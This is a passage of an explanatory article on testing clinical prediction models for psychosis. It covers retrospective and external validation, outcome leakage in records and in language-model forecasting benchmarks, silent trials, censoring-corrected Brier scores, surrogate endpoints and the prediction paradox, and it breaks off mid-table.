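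External validation tests a fixed model on people from a place, period or study that it was not built on. Ford and colleagues did this when they used the London weights. A new hospital is usually a harder test than a later year at the same hospital, but the later year may be more relevant to a hospital that plans to use its own model.

### Labels that only time can supply

Retrospective tests can also use answers that no expert could have given when the data were new. In 2026, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported on an AI system called REDMOD in *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*. They collected abdominal scans that radiologists had read as normal, from patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, and used the diagnosis to label each scan.

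HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage* (2026) reports that researchers trained the REDMOD model on 969 patients, 156 of whom were later diagnosed with cancer. They tested it on another 493, including 63 who were later diagnosed. According to Mayo Clinic, REDMOD flagged 73% of the prediagnostic scans (about 46 of the 63) and outperformed radiologists. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is 61% to 82%. Epocrates reports that, on outside data, the model correctly identified 81% of cancer-free patients from one group of hospitals and 87.5% of those in a public dataset.

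This is strong evidence that normal-looking scans contain information that radiologists miss, but weaker evidence that the model detects tumours. A patient diagnosed two years after a scan may have had a tiny tumour on the day of the scan, or a diseased pancreas that had not yet developed cancer, and the label is the same in both cases.

False alarms would also be a much bigger problem in screening than in the study. About 13% of the test patients were later diagnosed with cancer. Suppose instead that 50 of every 10,000 people scanned had a hidden cancer. At 73% sensitivity and 81% specificity, the model would flag about 37 of them and 1,890 people without cancer, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

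Psychosis researchers can use the same method by labelling an old interview, speech recording or brain scan with what happened to the patient years later. A model can then learn signs that no psychiatrist has noticed. However, the label is less certain than a cancer diagnosis because it is an interviewer's judgement.

### Clinicians' suspicions in the record

Medical records describe how clinicians responded to an illness as well as the illness itself. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may order a blood test. The order is in the record before anyone confirms sepsis, so a model can use it without using later data. But the model's prediction then partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, so its accuracy does not show that the model could have warned the doctor.

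Yang and colleagues give the example of an early sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes hospital record software. Its AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The drop is only a rough measure of how much the model's performance depended on doctors, because excluding those predictions also changes the mix of patients. In a similar check, an updated version's AUC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

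Records of what staff did can be highly predictive on their own. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published results of models with full records.

In psychiatry, the equivalent clues would be a referral to an early psychosis team, a first antipsychotic prescription or a sudden switch to weekly appointments. The London calculator also uses words such as "paranoia" and "delusions", which are in the notes because a clinician chose to record them. It may still help find patients whom a busy service has overlooked. To show that it can identify patients before clinicians suspect psychosis, researchers would have to test it on records from before the first sign of suspicion. Testing the model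 at another hospital does not solve this problem, because clinicians there will also record their suspicions.

### Language models that may have seen the answer

Large language models are also hard to test this way because their training data may include the outcomes they are asked to predict. Forecasting researchers argued about this in 2024, after the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine. On 177 past events, the bot was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The developers had tried to limit the bot to information available before each event.

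FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected that later information had contaminated the test and that the result did not seem to hold on other questions. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledged its interest in the dispute. FutureSearch also pointed out that the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the Brier scores: 0.0999 for the bot before the adjustment, 0.0934 after it, and 0.0952 for the crowd, whose forecasts had not been adjusted in the same way.

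FutureSearch made a different complaint about *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues. The study used 31 questions and treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which counts as equivalent to the human crowd's 0.19 under this rule.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which answers leak into such tests. One is through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset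 and 10% in another needed no real forecasting for reasons like this.

Old psychiatric records can have the same flaw. Researchers might include patients as soon as they become psychotic but include the others only after two full years of follow-up. Any record shorter than two years would then belong to someone who became psychotic, and a model could learn to predict psychosis from the length of the record.

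Search is another source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of two search engines on about 390 questions each. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that should have predated the question revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages, and others had added links to recent news beside an old article. On 93 questions, a language model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as always saying 50%, and improved to 0.11 with pages that leaked strong clues or the answer itself.

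Even with a perfect date filter, search results can hint at later events, because today's search engines rank old pages using what people now find important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, the top results were about American politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Even with search switched off, a model can still draw on what it learned in training. Developers publish a date at which a model's knowledge ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is approximate. They recommend leaving a margin of a few months after it or using only events after the model's release.

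A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after the models' training ended, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the models still did better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. This was probably because they knew more about the world just after their cutoff than about the world many months later. Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from memorised answers using scores alone.

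They propose two remedies. An auditor can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since without leakage error should rise gradually, or compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the events. Using such methods on leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five models that would have looked suspicious under the common check.

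Even a faint trace of the answer in a model's training data can distort its score. Suppose the model would give an event a 40% chance without that trace, and the event happens. Its Brier score, a measure of error, would be 0.36. If the trace moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

Hospital records are rarely on the public web, so a language model's training data is less likely to include whether the 19-year-old became psychotic than who won an election. The model is more likely to have access to the outcome if developers trained it on the hospital's own notes, or if it can search a live record system during the test.

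### Accuracy lost on new patients

Small samples can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Smucny, Cannon and colleagues (2025) checked their own work for this problem in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*. Their best model had predicted psychosis with 90% accuracy within NAPLS-3, a North American study of high-risk people. When they trained the same kind of model on NAPLS-3 and tested it on an earlier study, NAPLS-2, accuracy fell to 77% and sensitivity fell from 79% to 41%. Only 14% of the people in NAPLS-2 developed psychosis, so a prediction that no one would do so would have been correct 86% of the time.

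Smucny and colleagues blame overfitting, differences between the two groups, and the small number of people (62) who became psychotic in the training data. The original figures suggest the first test may also have been too easy. A sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 92% are possible together only if roughly a third or more of the test cases became psychotic, but the real share in NAPLS-3 was 10%. In the later study, the researchers balanced the training data with artificial cases that resembled real patients with psychosis. If the earlier test set included artificial cases, some may have been near-copies of patients in the training set.

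*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) is the most thorough demonstration of this problem in psychiatry. It used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had results at four weeks. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode, two adults with chronic illness, one older adults and one teenagers. The models used up to 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment, to predict whether a patient would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks.

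| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

Chance is 50%. Cross-validation within a trial exposed much of the overfitting but still overestimated how well the models would do elsewhere. Training on four trials at once did not help. The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with a second type of model.

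Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may have lacked necessary data such as patients' social circumstances, or the outcome may depend too heavily on how each trial recruited and treated people. The first explanation can't fully account for the failure, because the models did poorly even between the most similar trials. The trials were also more alike than ordinary clinics would be, since they measured symptoms on the same scale and the same drug company funded them all. As a compromise, Chekroud and colleagues suggest building a model in a large health system and testing it on later patients there, while accepting that it may fail elsewhere.

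These models predicted four-week response to a drug, which may be harder to predict than psychosis in high-risk patients. *Toward Generalizable and Transdiagnostic Tools for Psychosis Prediction* (Koutsouleris, Worthington and colleagues, 2021) is the best comparison for psychosis. In it, the PRONIA and NAPLS-2 teams tested models on each other's patients. NAPLS-2 had followed 596 high-risk people, 84 of whom developed psychosis. Its calculator used six variables that PRONIA had also measured: age, unusual or suspicious thoughts, two cognitive tests, recent decline in social functioning, and family history. It flagged anyone with an estimated risk of at least 20%, with a balanced accuracy of 67% in NAPLS-2.

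The calculator did worse when the researchers first applied it in Europe. Among the PRONIA patients who met the same high-risk criteria as those in NAPLS-2, it predicted 10 of 22 transitions to psychosis and gave 30 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. PRONIA's patients were more than five years older on average and had milder symptoms, so their estimated risks were too low. The researchers then shifted each variable so its average matched the NAPLS-2 average. With this change, the calculator predicted 16 of the 22 transitions and gave 39 false alarms, and its balanced accuracy rose to 68%.

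This adjustment used no information about who became psychotic, so the outcomes did not leak into the predictions. But it required data on a group of local patients, which a new clinic might not have. The result therefore supports the calculator only when it is adjusted to local patients. Earlier tests at single sites also gave uneven results. In the United States, sensitivity was 58% to 71% and specificity was 73% to 77%. In Shanghai, sensitivity was 72% but specificity was only 46%.

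The researchers also trained models on PRONIA's patients and tested them on NAPLS-2's. Models trained on all of PRONIA's patients, including those with depression, had an average balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 57% for models trained only on the patients who met the NAPLS-2 criteria. The larger group had only four more transitions, so Koutsouleris and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to its wider range of patients.

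The psychosis models lost less accuracy on new patients than the drug-response models did, perhaps because they relied on a few variables that earlier research had already linked to psychosis. They were also less accurate to begin with. The adjusted calculator's predictions were informative, but only modestly. Among PRONIA patients in the group with matching criteria, 29% of the 55 it flagged became psychotic, compared with 17% of the whole group.

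### What a good result justifies

A retrospective result is most trustworthy when the model was frozen, the patients came from another service or a later period, and the researchers included everyone eligible instead of picking clear cases. A good result under these conditions shows that the model can predict outcomes for similar patients who receive similar care, which is enough to justify testing it on live cases. A bad result can be even more useful, because a model that fails despite the usual advantages of a retrospective test is unlikely to do well in a clinic.

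Testing on outcomes already recorded does not show that patients would benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a system called PANDA that had a specificity of 99.9% in the past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients. According to the review, even this did not establish that using the system leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival. REDMOD's developers likewise call prospective validation "paramount" in a press release from BMJ Group (2026).

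Old records also usually cannot show that a model predicts psychosis better than psychiatrists. Radiologists can reread an old scan without knowing what happened to the patient, so a fair comparison with a model is possible years later. But a psychiatrist cannot interview a patient as they were at the first visit, and few clinics record a percentage risk for each patient. Researchers can therefore score the model, but they cannot compare it with clinicians unless someone asked the clinicians for a forecast at the time, as PRONIA did.

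## Locking predictions and waiting for the outcome

A fair comparison between a model and psychiatrists requires both to commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In prospective validation, researchers record the forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. This prevents most of the leaks that can spoil a test on old records, because the outcome has not happened yet when the model makes its forecast. For psychosis, however, a test with enough patients to tell a good model from a good clinician takes three to five years or more, and AI companies usually replace their models sooner than that.

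### Running a locked test

Researchers first freeze the model, as in a retrospective test. For a large language model, this means recording the exact version, its instructions and the settings that control randomness in its answers. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may change or retire it during the study, so researchers should keep a copy where they can.

Researchers also decide in advance how they will score the forecasts. A team that could choose afterwards among three time horizons and four measures of accuracy would have twelve chances to find a flattering result. The AMP SCZ programme, a large international study of high-risk patients, set out its approach in *Data analysis strategies for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program* (2025) while it was still collecting data. Its analysts based their design decisions on older studies.

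When a patient arrives, the model estimates a probability from the information available that day, and a clinician who has not seen the model's estimate gives one too. A computer stores both in a file with the date. To prove later that nobody altered the file, researchers can compute its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the contents, and deposit the hash with an outside body. For the 19-year-old, the file would contain the model's 60% and the psychiatrist's 15%.

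The people treating the patient must not see the model's forecast, because they might act on it and prevent the psychosis it predicted. Running a model on live cases while hiding its output is called silent deployment, or a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a silent trial at a London children's hospital. Over six months, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions of heart patients, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them.

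Silent deployment can expose faults that a test on old records missed. *The silent trial* (2022) reports on a model that used images to identify infants with a blocked, swollen kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The live patients differed from those in development in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two independent sets of live cases. They needed new cases because they had used the first set to guide their corrections.

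That model's errors showed up quickly because doctors could soon tell whether a kidney was blocked. For psychosis, the first months of a silent trial can reveal only practical faults. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a cardiology review, recommends checking for missing data, delays and patients unlike those the model was built for. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare.

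Researchers then have to follow every patient, including those the model cleared. If only flagged patients came back for interviews, researchers would never discover the transitions the model missed, and the model's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The interviewers should not know the forecasts, because a suspicion that borders on delusion is easier to score as psychotic in someone the model has labelled high-risk.

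### How long the answer takes

How much a study can show depends largely on how many patients become psychotic. PRONIA had 26 such patients, so a sensitivity of 85% had a 95% interval of 66% to 94%. With 100 transitions to psychosis, a sensitivity of 80% would have an interval of 71% to 87%. Suppose that among these 100, the model caught 20 that clinicians missed, and clinicians caught 8 that the model missed. If the model and clinicians were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. One hundred transitions are therefore just enough to detect a 12-point difference in sensitivity like this one, but probably not a 5-point difference.

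If 20% of high-risk patients become psychotic within two years, a study needs 500 patients to observe 100 transitions to psychosis. If a quarter drop out, it must enrol about 667. Clinics that together enrol 200 a year would take three years and four months to recruit them, and the last patient would then need two years of follow-up. The results would come more than five years after enrolment began, when the clinics would probably be using another model.

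Predicting psychosis over a shorter period shortens the wait, but the study then needs more patients because a smaller share of them develop psychosis in that time. The table uses the newer transition rates and assumes that nobody drops out.

| Forecast period | Share who become psychotic | Patients needed for 100 transitions | Study length at 200 patients a year | Study length at 700 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
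| 6 months | 8% | 1,250 | 6.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 14% | 714 | 4.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 years | 20% | 500 | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 years | 27% | 370 | 4.9 years | 3.5 years |

If a study recruits 200 patients a year, testing six-month forecasts takes over two years longer than testing two-year forecasts. Recruiting faster saves much more time than shortening the forecast.

Short forecasts also favour a model that only identifies patients already close to the threshold for psychosis. It may do much worse with someone whose psychosis begins in the second year. Still, a study can collect the model's forecasts at several horizons and score each one when its period ends. If the six-month forecasts are badly wrong, the model's overseers have a reason to stop early.

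Each time researchers check the results, a lucky streak has another chance to pass as success. To limit this risk, they can plan a few checks and set a stricter standard for each. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) also points to confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often researchers check.

### The largest group of patients now under study

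The two-year study described in *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)* (Wannan, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) shows what a large test of this kind requires. It follows people aged 12 to 30 in 13 countries. Participants are interviewed, take cognitive tests, have brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and give blood and saliva. Many also answer daily questions on their phones. The main outcome is whether participants develop psychosis within one or two years, but researchers also record whether high-risk symptoms persist or go away.

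The programme aimed to enrol 1,977 high-risk people and exceeded that target. Counts range from 2,040 in *Sample Ascertainment and Recruitment Sources in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* to 2,109 in Psychiatric News (2025). Recruitment ran from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025, according to Corcoran's *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ) Overview*, or roughly 700 high-risk people a year. The full data set will not be complete until June 2027, according to *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia*, a 2025 planning document from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). The study began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and will have taken about five years.

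Wannan and colleagues chose the sample size mainly for building a model. They assumed that 15% of patients would become psychotic in a year and calculated that a model with up to 30 parameters would need 1,100 to 1,300 people. They also set aside 200 high-risk people whose data they will not distribute, so that finished models can be tested on data that their builders have not seen.

These 200 people should be enough to show whether a model with an AUC of at least 0.7 performs better than chance. But at transition rates of 15% to 20%, only 30 to 40 of them will become psychotic. If a model identified 32 of 40, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 65% to 90%, not much narrower than PRONIA's. The reserved group is therefore too small to settle most disputes about whether a model is better than clinicians.

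### Scoring later models on the same patients

If researchers store the data they collect at the first visit, they can test later models without starting a new study. They run each model on the stored data and compare its forecasts with outcomes recorded since then. AMP SCZ is well suited to this. *Enabling FAIR data stewardship in complex international multi-site studies* (2025) reports about 50 gigabytes of raw data per participant and projects over 100 terabytes in total. The programme will also keep leftover blood, saliva and DNA samples indefinitely, so future researchers can run tests that do not exist yet.

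Researchers have already run language models on the stored interviews. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026) compared the models' symptom scores with those of trained researchers, using 4,691 interview segments from 556 visits. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (2026) did similar work, mainly with transcripts from 348 English-speaking patients. Both studies measured agreement with human raters, not whether a model could forecast psychosis. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* (2026) tested whether a score based on factors such as childhood trauma and cannabis use could distinguish 1,642 high-risk people from 519 controls when they joined, so it didn't test forecasting either.

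A stored test has some of the weaknesses of any retrospective test. A later model can use only the data that the original researchers kept. AMP SCZ's raw recordings cannot leave the research networks that made them, so outside researchers get redacted transcripts, along with measurements that earlier software extracted from voices and faces. A model also cannot ask the 19-year-old a follow-up question about the classmates, even if better questioning would be its main advantage.

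Once outcomes circulate, developers may train on them or adjust their models until the results look good. Testing many models on the same cases can mislead even honest developers. If 20 models each had a true sensitivity of 80% and made independent errors, the best score on 100 transitions would average about 87% by chance alone. To limit these problems, a custodian can keep the outcomes secret, run each frozen model once and publish every score. Teams can also deposit forecasts for AMP SCZ participants before the programme releases their outcomes, which would make part of the test truly locked.

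Patients who joined the study in 2022 may also differ from patients in 2030 in the drugs and other treatments they receive and in how doctors refer them. A model that does well on the earlier patients will still need a shorter silent trial on current ones.

Clinicians' forecasts are harder to store for the comparison. The summary of measures by Wannan and colleagues does not mention asking clinicians for a forecast. If nobody asked at the time, psychiatrists within the networks could still make forecasts by watching the recorded interviews without knowing the outcomes. They would have less information than a psychiatrist in the room, but they and the model could work from the same recording.

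### Patients whose outcomes stay unknown

Researchers lose touch with some patients even in well-run studies. In *Detection of psychosis risk* (2026), a Spanish study of an interview, researchers saw 30 of 36 high-risk patients again after six months, and one of the 30 had become psychotic. The transition rate for all 36 was therefore between 3%, if all six missing patients stayed well, and 19%, if all six became psychotic.

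An outcome is censored when follow-up ends before the forecast period does, either because the patient dropped out or because they joined too recently. In the German group that Schultze-Lutter studied, follow-up ranged from 14 months to over ten years. If a patient was well when last seen at 14 months, a two-year forecast of "no psychosis" cannot be counted as correct. In early 2025, Corcoran reported that 61 AMP SCZ participants had become psychotic. At that point, 1,946 had reached the two-month visit but only 676 had reached the one-year visit. Dividing 61 by either number would give a misleading rate, since most participants had not yet had a full year to fall ill.

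Leaving out everyone with an unknown outcome also causes bias. If a patient becomes psychotic early, the outcome is known at once, but a patient who stays well must remain in the study for two years before the outcome is known. The patients with known outcomes will therefore include too many who became psychotic.

Graf, Schmoor and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, corrected the Brier score for this by giving some patients extra weight. For forecasts of psychosis by time t, the score is

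Brier score(t) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here n is the number of patients, pᵢ is a patient's forecast risk, and yᵢ is 1 if psychosis began by time t and 0 if it did not. The weight wᵢ depends on G, the estimated probability of still being in follow-up at a given time. Patients who dropped out before t get a weight of 0. Patients who became psychotic get 1/G, with G taken just before their psychosis began, and those still well at t get 1/G(t). This method is called inverse probability of censoring weighting.

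Take four patients with two-year forecasts:

| Patient | Forecast | What happened | Squared error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Psychosis in month 6 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.160 |
| B | 20% | Dropped out in month 12 | Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30% | Well at month 24 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.135 |
| D | 10% | Well at month 24 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

Nobody had dropped out when A became psychotic, so A has a weight of 1. In month 12, B left, which was one of the three remaining patients. The chance of staying was two in three, so C and D each get a weight of 1.5 to make up for B. The weighted errors add up to 0.31, and dividing by four gives a score of about 0.078. Leaving B out would raise the score to 0.26 / 3, or about 0.087, because A would count for a third of the patients instead of a quarter.

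The correction works only if the people who leave resemble those who stay. If B stayed well, the score with complete data would have been 0.075, close to the estimate. If B stopped coming because psychosis was beginning, the score would have been 0.225, almost three times the estimate. Researchers can adjust the weights for things they measured beforehand, such as the severity of symptoms, but no formula can replace finding out what happened to B. Hospital records or a call to the family may help, if the patient has agreed.

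Deaths need different treatment from dropouts, because someone who has died can no longer develop psychosis. Statisticians call an event that rules out the outcome a competing risk. Suppose 20 of 100 elderly patients die in the first year, and 20 of the remaining 80 develop dementia in the second. The risk of dementia within two years is 20%. A standard survival analysis that treats deaths as dropouts would give 25%, which is the risk if nobody died. Scoring a forecast of what will actually happen should count people who die without the illness as not having developed it.

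Few high-risk patients are old enough for this to matter much. Antipsychotic treatment is a more common complication in psychosis studies. It may delay psychosis without ruling it out, so it fits neither category well. Researchers should decide before the study begins how they will count patients who start taking these drugs.

### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Solozobov calls the wait between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". During this time, some methods use the model's probabilities in place of the missing outcomes. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each pending case as partly positive and partly negative. A patient with a 60% forecast of psychosis would count as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. If the model flags 100 patients with an average forecast of 40%,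 the method estimates that 40 of those warnings are correct. Real outcomes replace these fractions as they arrive.

This is useful for record-keeping but weak as evidence, because the estimate relies on the forecasts it is supposed to check. Prati and de Faria show that its bias depends on the model's calibration error. If only 20 of the 100 patients develop psychosis, the estimate is double the true figure, and nobody will know until the outcomes come in. A model built on the older, higher figures for psychosis risk would have had this problem, because an estimate based on its forecasts would have matched them. In tests that included four real data sets, the method recovered sensitivity in some cases but only partly corrected specificity and positive predictive value.

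Another option is to watch for changes in the data the model receives. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, hiding for 30 to 180 days whether each was fraudulent. A combination of warning signs caught every simulated change that altered the mix of transactions. It missed changes that left the transactions looking the same but altered which of them were fraudulent, and no method could have caught these without outcomes. In a psychosis clinic, such a monitor would detect that patients were getting younger, but not that stronger cannabis had made the same reported use more dangerous.

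Overseers also need to keep the original forecast separate from any that the model makes during the wait. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, distinguish an "arrival" prediction from a "refined" one, which the model makes for the same case after learning from other cases. A clinic that must choose a treatment at the first visit can use only the arrival prediction. AMP SCZ's planned forecasts will use all the data collected up to the two-month visit. The extra data may make them more accurate, as data from later weeks did for van Opstal and colleagues' forecasts of remission. But they cannot show how well a model would have advised the clinic at the first visit.

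### Early substitutes for late outcomes

A surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome, could shorten the wait. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends that silent trials measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For psychosis, this might be a change in symptoms after two months. But correlation can be dangerously misleading, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed.

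After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to continue on one of the two drugs or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, even though they had improved the surrogate, the frequency of extra heartbeats.

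Two years earlier, Ross Prentice had set out the standard conditions for a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989):

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment.

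Extra heartbeats did not meet the fourth condition. Patients on the drugs had fewer of them but died more often, because the drugs could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. This condition is very hard to confirm, since a study that is too small can miss a remaining effect.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining many early measurements, on the reasoning that together they may capture effects that any one of them would miss. Researchers first use an older data set, in which the late outcomes are known, to estimate the average late outcome Y for people with early measurements S and background characteristics X:

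h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate this index for everyone in a new trial. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group:

effect = E[h(S, X) | treated] − E[h(S, X) | control]

Suppose older studies show that 50% of patients whose symptoms have worsened after six months develop psychosis within three years, compared with 20% of those whose symptoms are unchanged and 5% of those whose symptoms have improved. In a new trial, 10% of treated patients have worsened after six months, 40% are unchanged and 50% have improved. Among untreated patients, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. Weighting the three risks by these shares gives an average index of 15.5% with treatment and 24.5% without, so after six months the researchers can estimate that treatment prevents nine cases of psychosis per 100 patients over three years.

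The estimate depends on three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures on average. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, which is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the whole set of measurements. And the early measurements must predict the late outcome in the new trial as they did in the older data. If a drug temporarily relieves symptoms without changing the course of the illness, the second assumption fails and the nine cases counted as prevented may still occur.

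Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the index on a randomised job-training programme in California with nine years of employment records. Using employment in the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The result is encouraging, but the setting was favourable because the early and late measurements were both of employment, and people with a job now are more likely to have one later.

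Surrogates have a further weakness when the aim is to show that a model predicts better than experts. They can expose a model that is worse than existing knowledge, but they may also penalise one that improves on it. Suppose a model finds a pattern in patients' speech that no early measure captures. Among patients whose symptoms are unchanged at six months, it gives half a 35% risk and the other half 5%. If older data put the risk for all of them at 20%, both forecasts look wrong by 15 points, even though both might turn out to be correct.

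### Which early measures could serve for psychosis

No early measure has yet filled this role in psychiatry, and *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of successful precedents among the field's main gaps. The paper describes two levels of surrogate that American drug regulators recognise. A validated surrogate, such as bone density for osteoporosis drugs, can support ordinary approval without further trials of the late benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate can also support approval, but the company must then run trials to confirm the benefit. Regulators accepted a blood marker of nerve damage on this basis for a drug against an inherited form of motor neurone disease.

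Symptoms are the most obvious candidate, since psychosis by definition begins when they cross a threshold, but they fluctuate and respond to drugs. In the Spanish study, the average score for psychotic-like symptoms fell from 10.0 to 7.8 in six months, but half the patients had prescriptions for antipsychotics, and people often seek help when their symptoms are at their worst. Persistent symptoms also predict psychosis poorly. Wannan and colleagues cite a finding that, among patients who do not become psychotic, only about half are free of high-risk symptoms after one year, and almost the same share after three.

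Biological measures might reveal more than symptoms do. AMP SCZ records mismatch negativity, the brain's automatic electrical response to an unexpected sound, because earlier work had linked measures of this kind to schizophrenia or to outcomes in high-risk patients. It repeats its biological tests after two months because some evidence suggests that changes over that time help predict what happens later. Speech, sleep and movement, which phones and watches can track daily, are other candidates. Autism research is slightly ahead. Khalsa and colleagues report that an EEG response to faces and an eye-tracking measure were the first psychiatric biomarkers to enter the FDA's qualification programme. Neither has qualified yet, and the EEG measure would probably be used to sort patients into groups, not to replace an outcome.

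When AMP SCZ's two-year outcomes are complete, researchers will be able to measure how well each two-month change predicted psychosis. That will address Prentice's third condition but not the fourth, because the study assigns no treatments. A separate AMP SCZ trial is now testing whether a drug detectably changes such measures within 12 to 16 weeks. Only longer follow-up of patients in trials like this could show whether a drug that improves the early measure also prevents psychosis.

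## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A locked test works only while nobody acts on the forecasts. Once a clinic uses them to choose treatments, the outcomes depend partly on the model. Waiting longer does not separate the model's accuracy from the effects of using it.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 high-risk patients a 50% risk of psychosis without treatment, and it is right. The clinic gives them all a treatment that halves the risk, so 25 become psychotic instead of 50. Judged by these outcomes, the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this the prediction paradox in *The risks of risk assessment*. The same 25 cases would have occurred if the true risk had been 25% and the treatment useless, so the clinic cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the model was accurate or the treatment worked.

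The opposite mistake is more dangerous. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It forecasts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all. With illustrative numbers, the results might look like this:

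| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | Treated, 60 survive | Treated, 60 survive |
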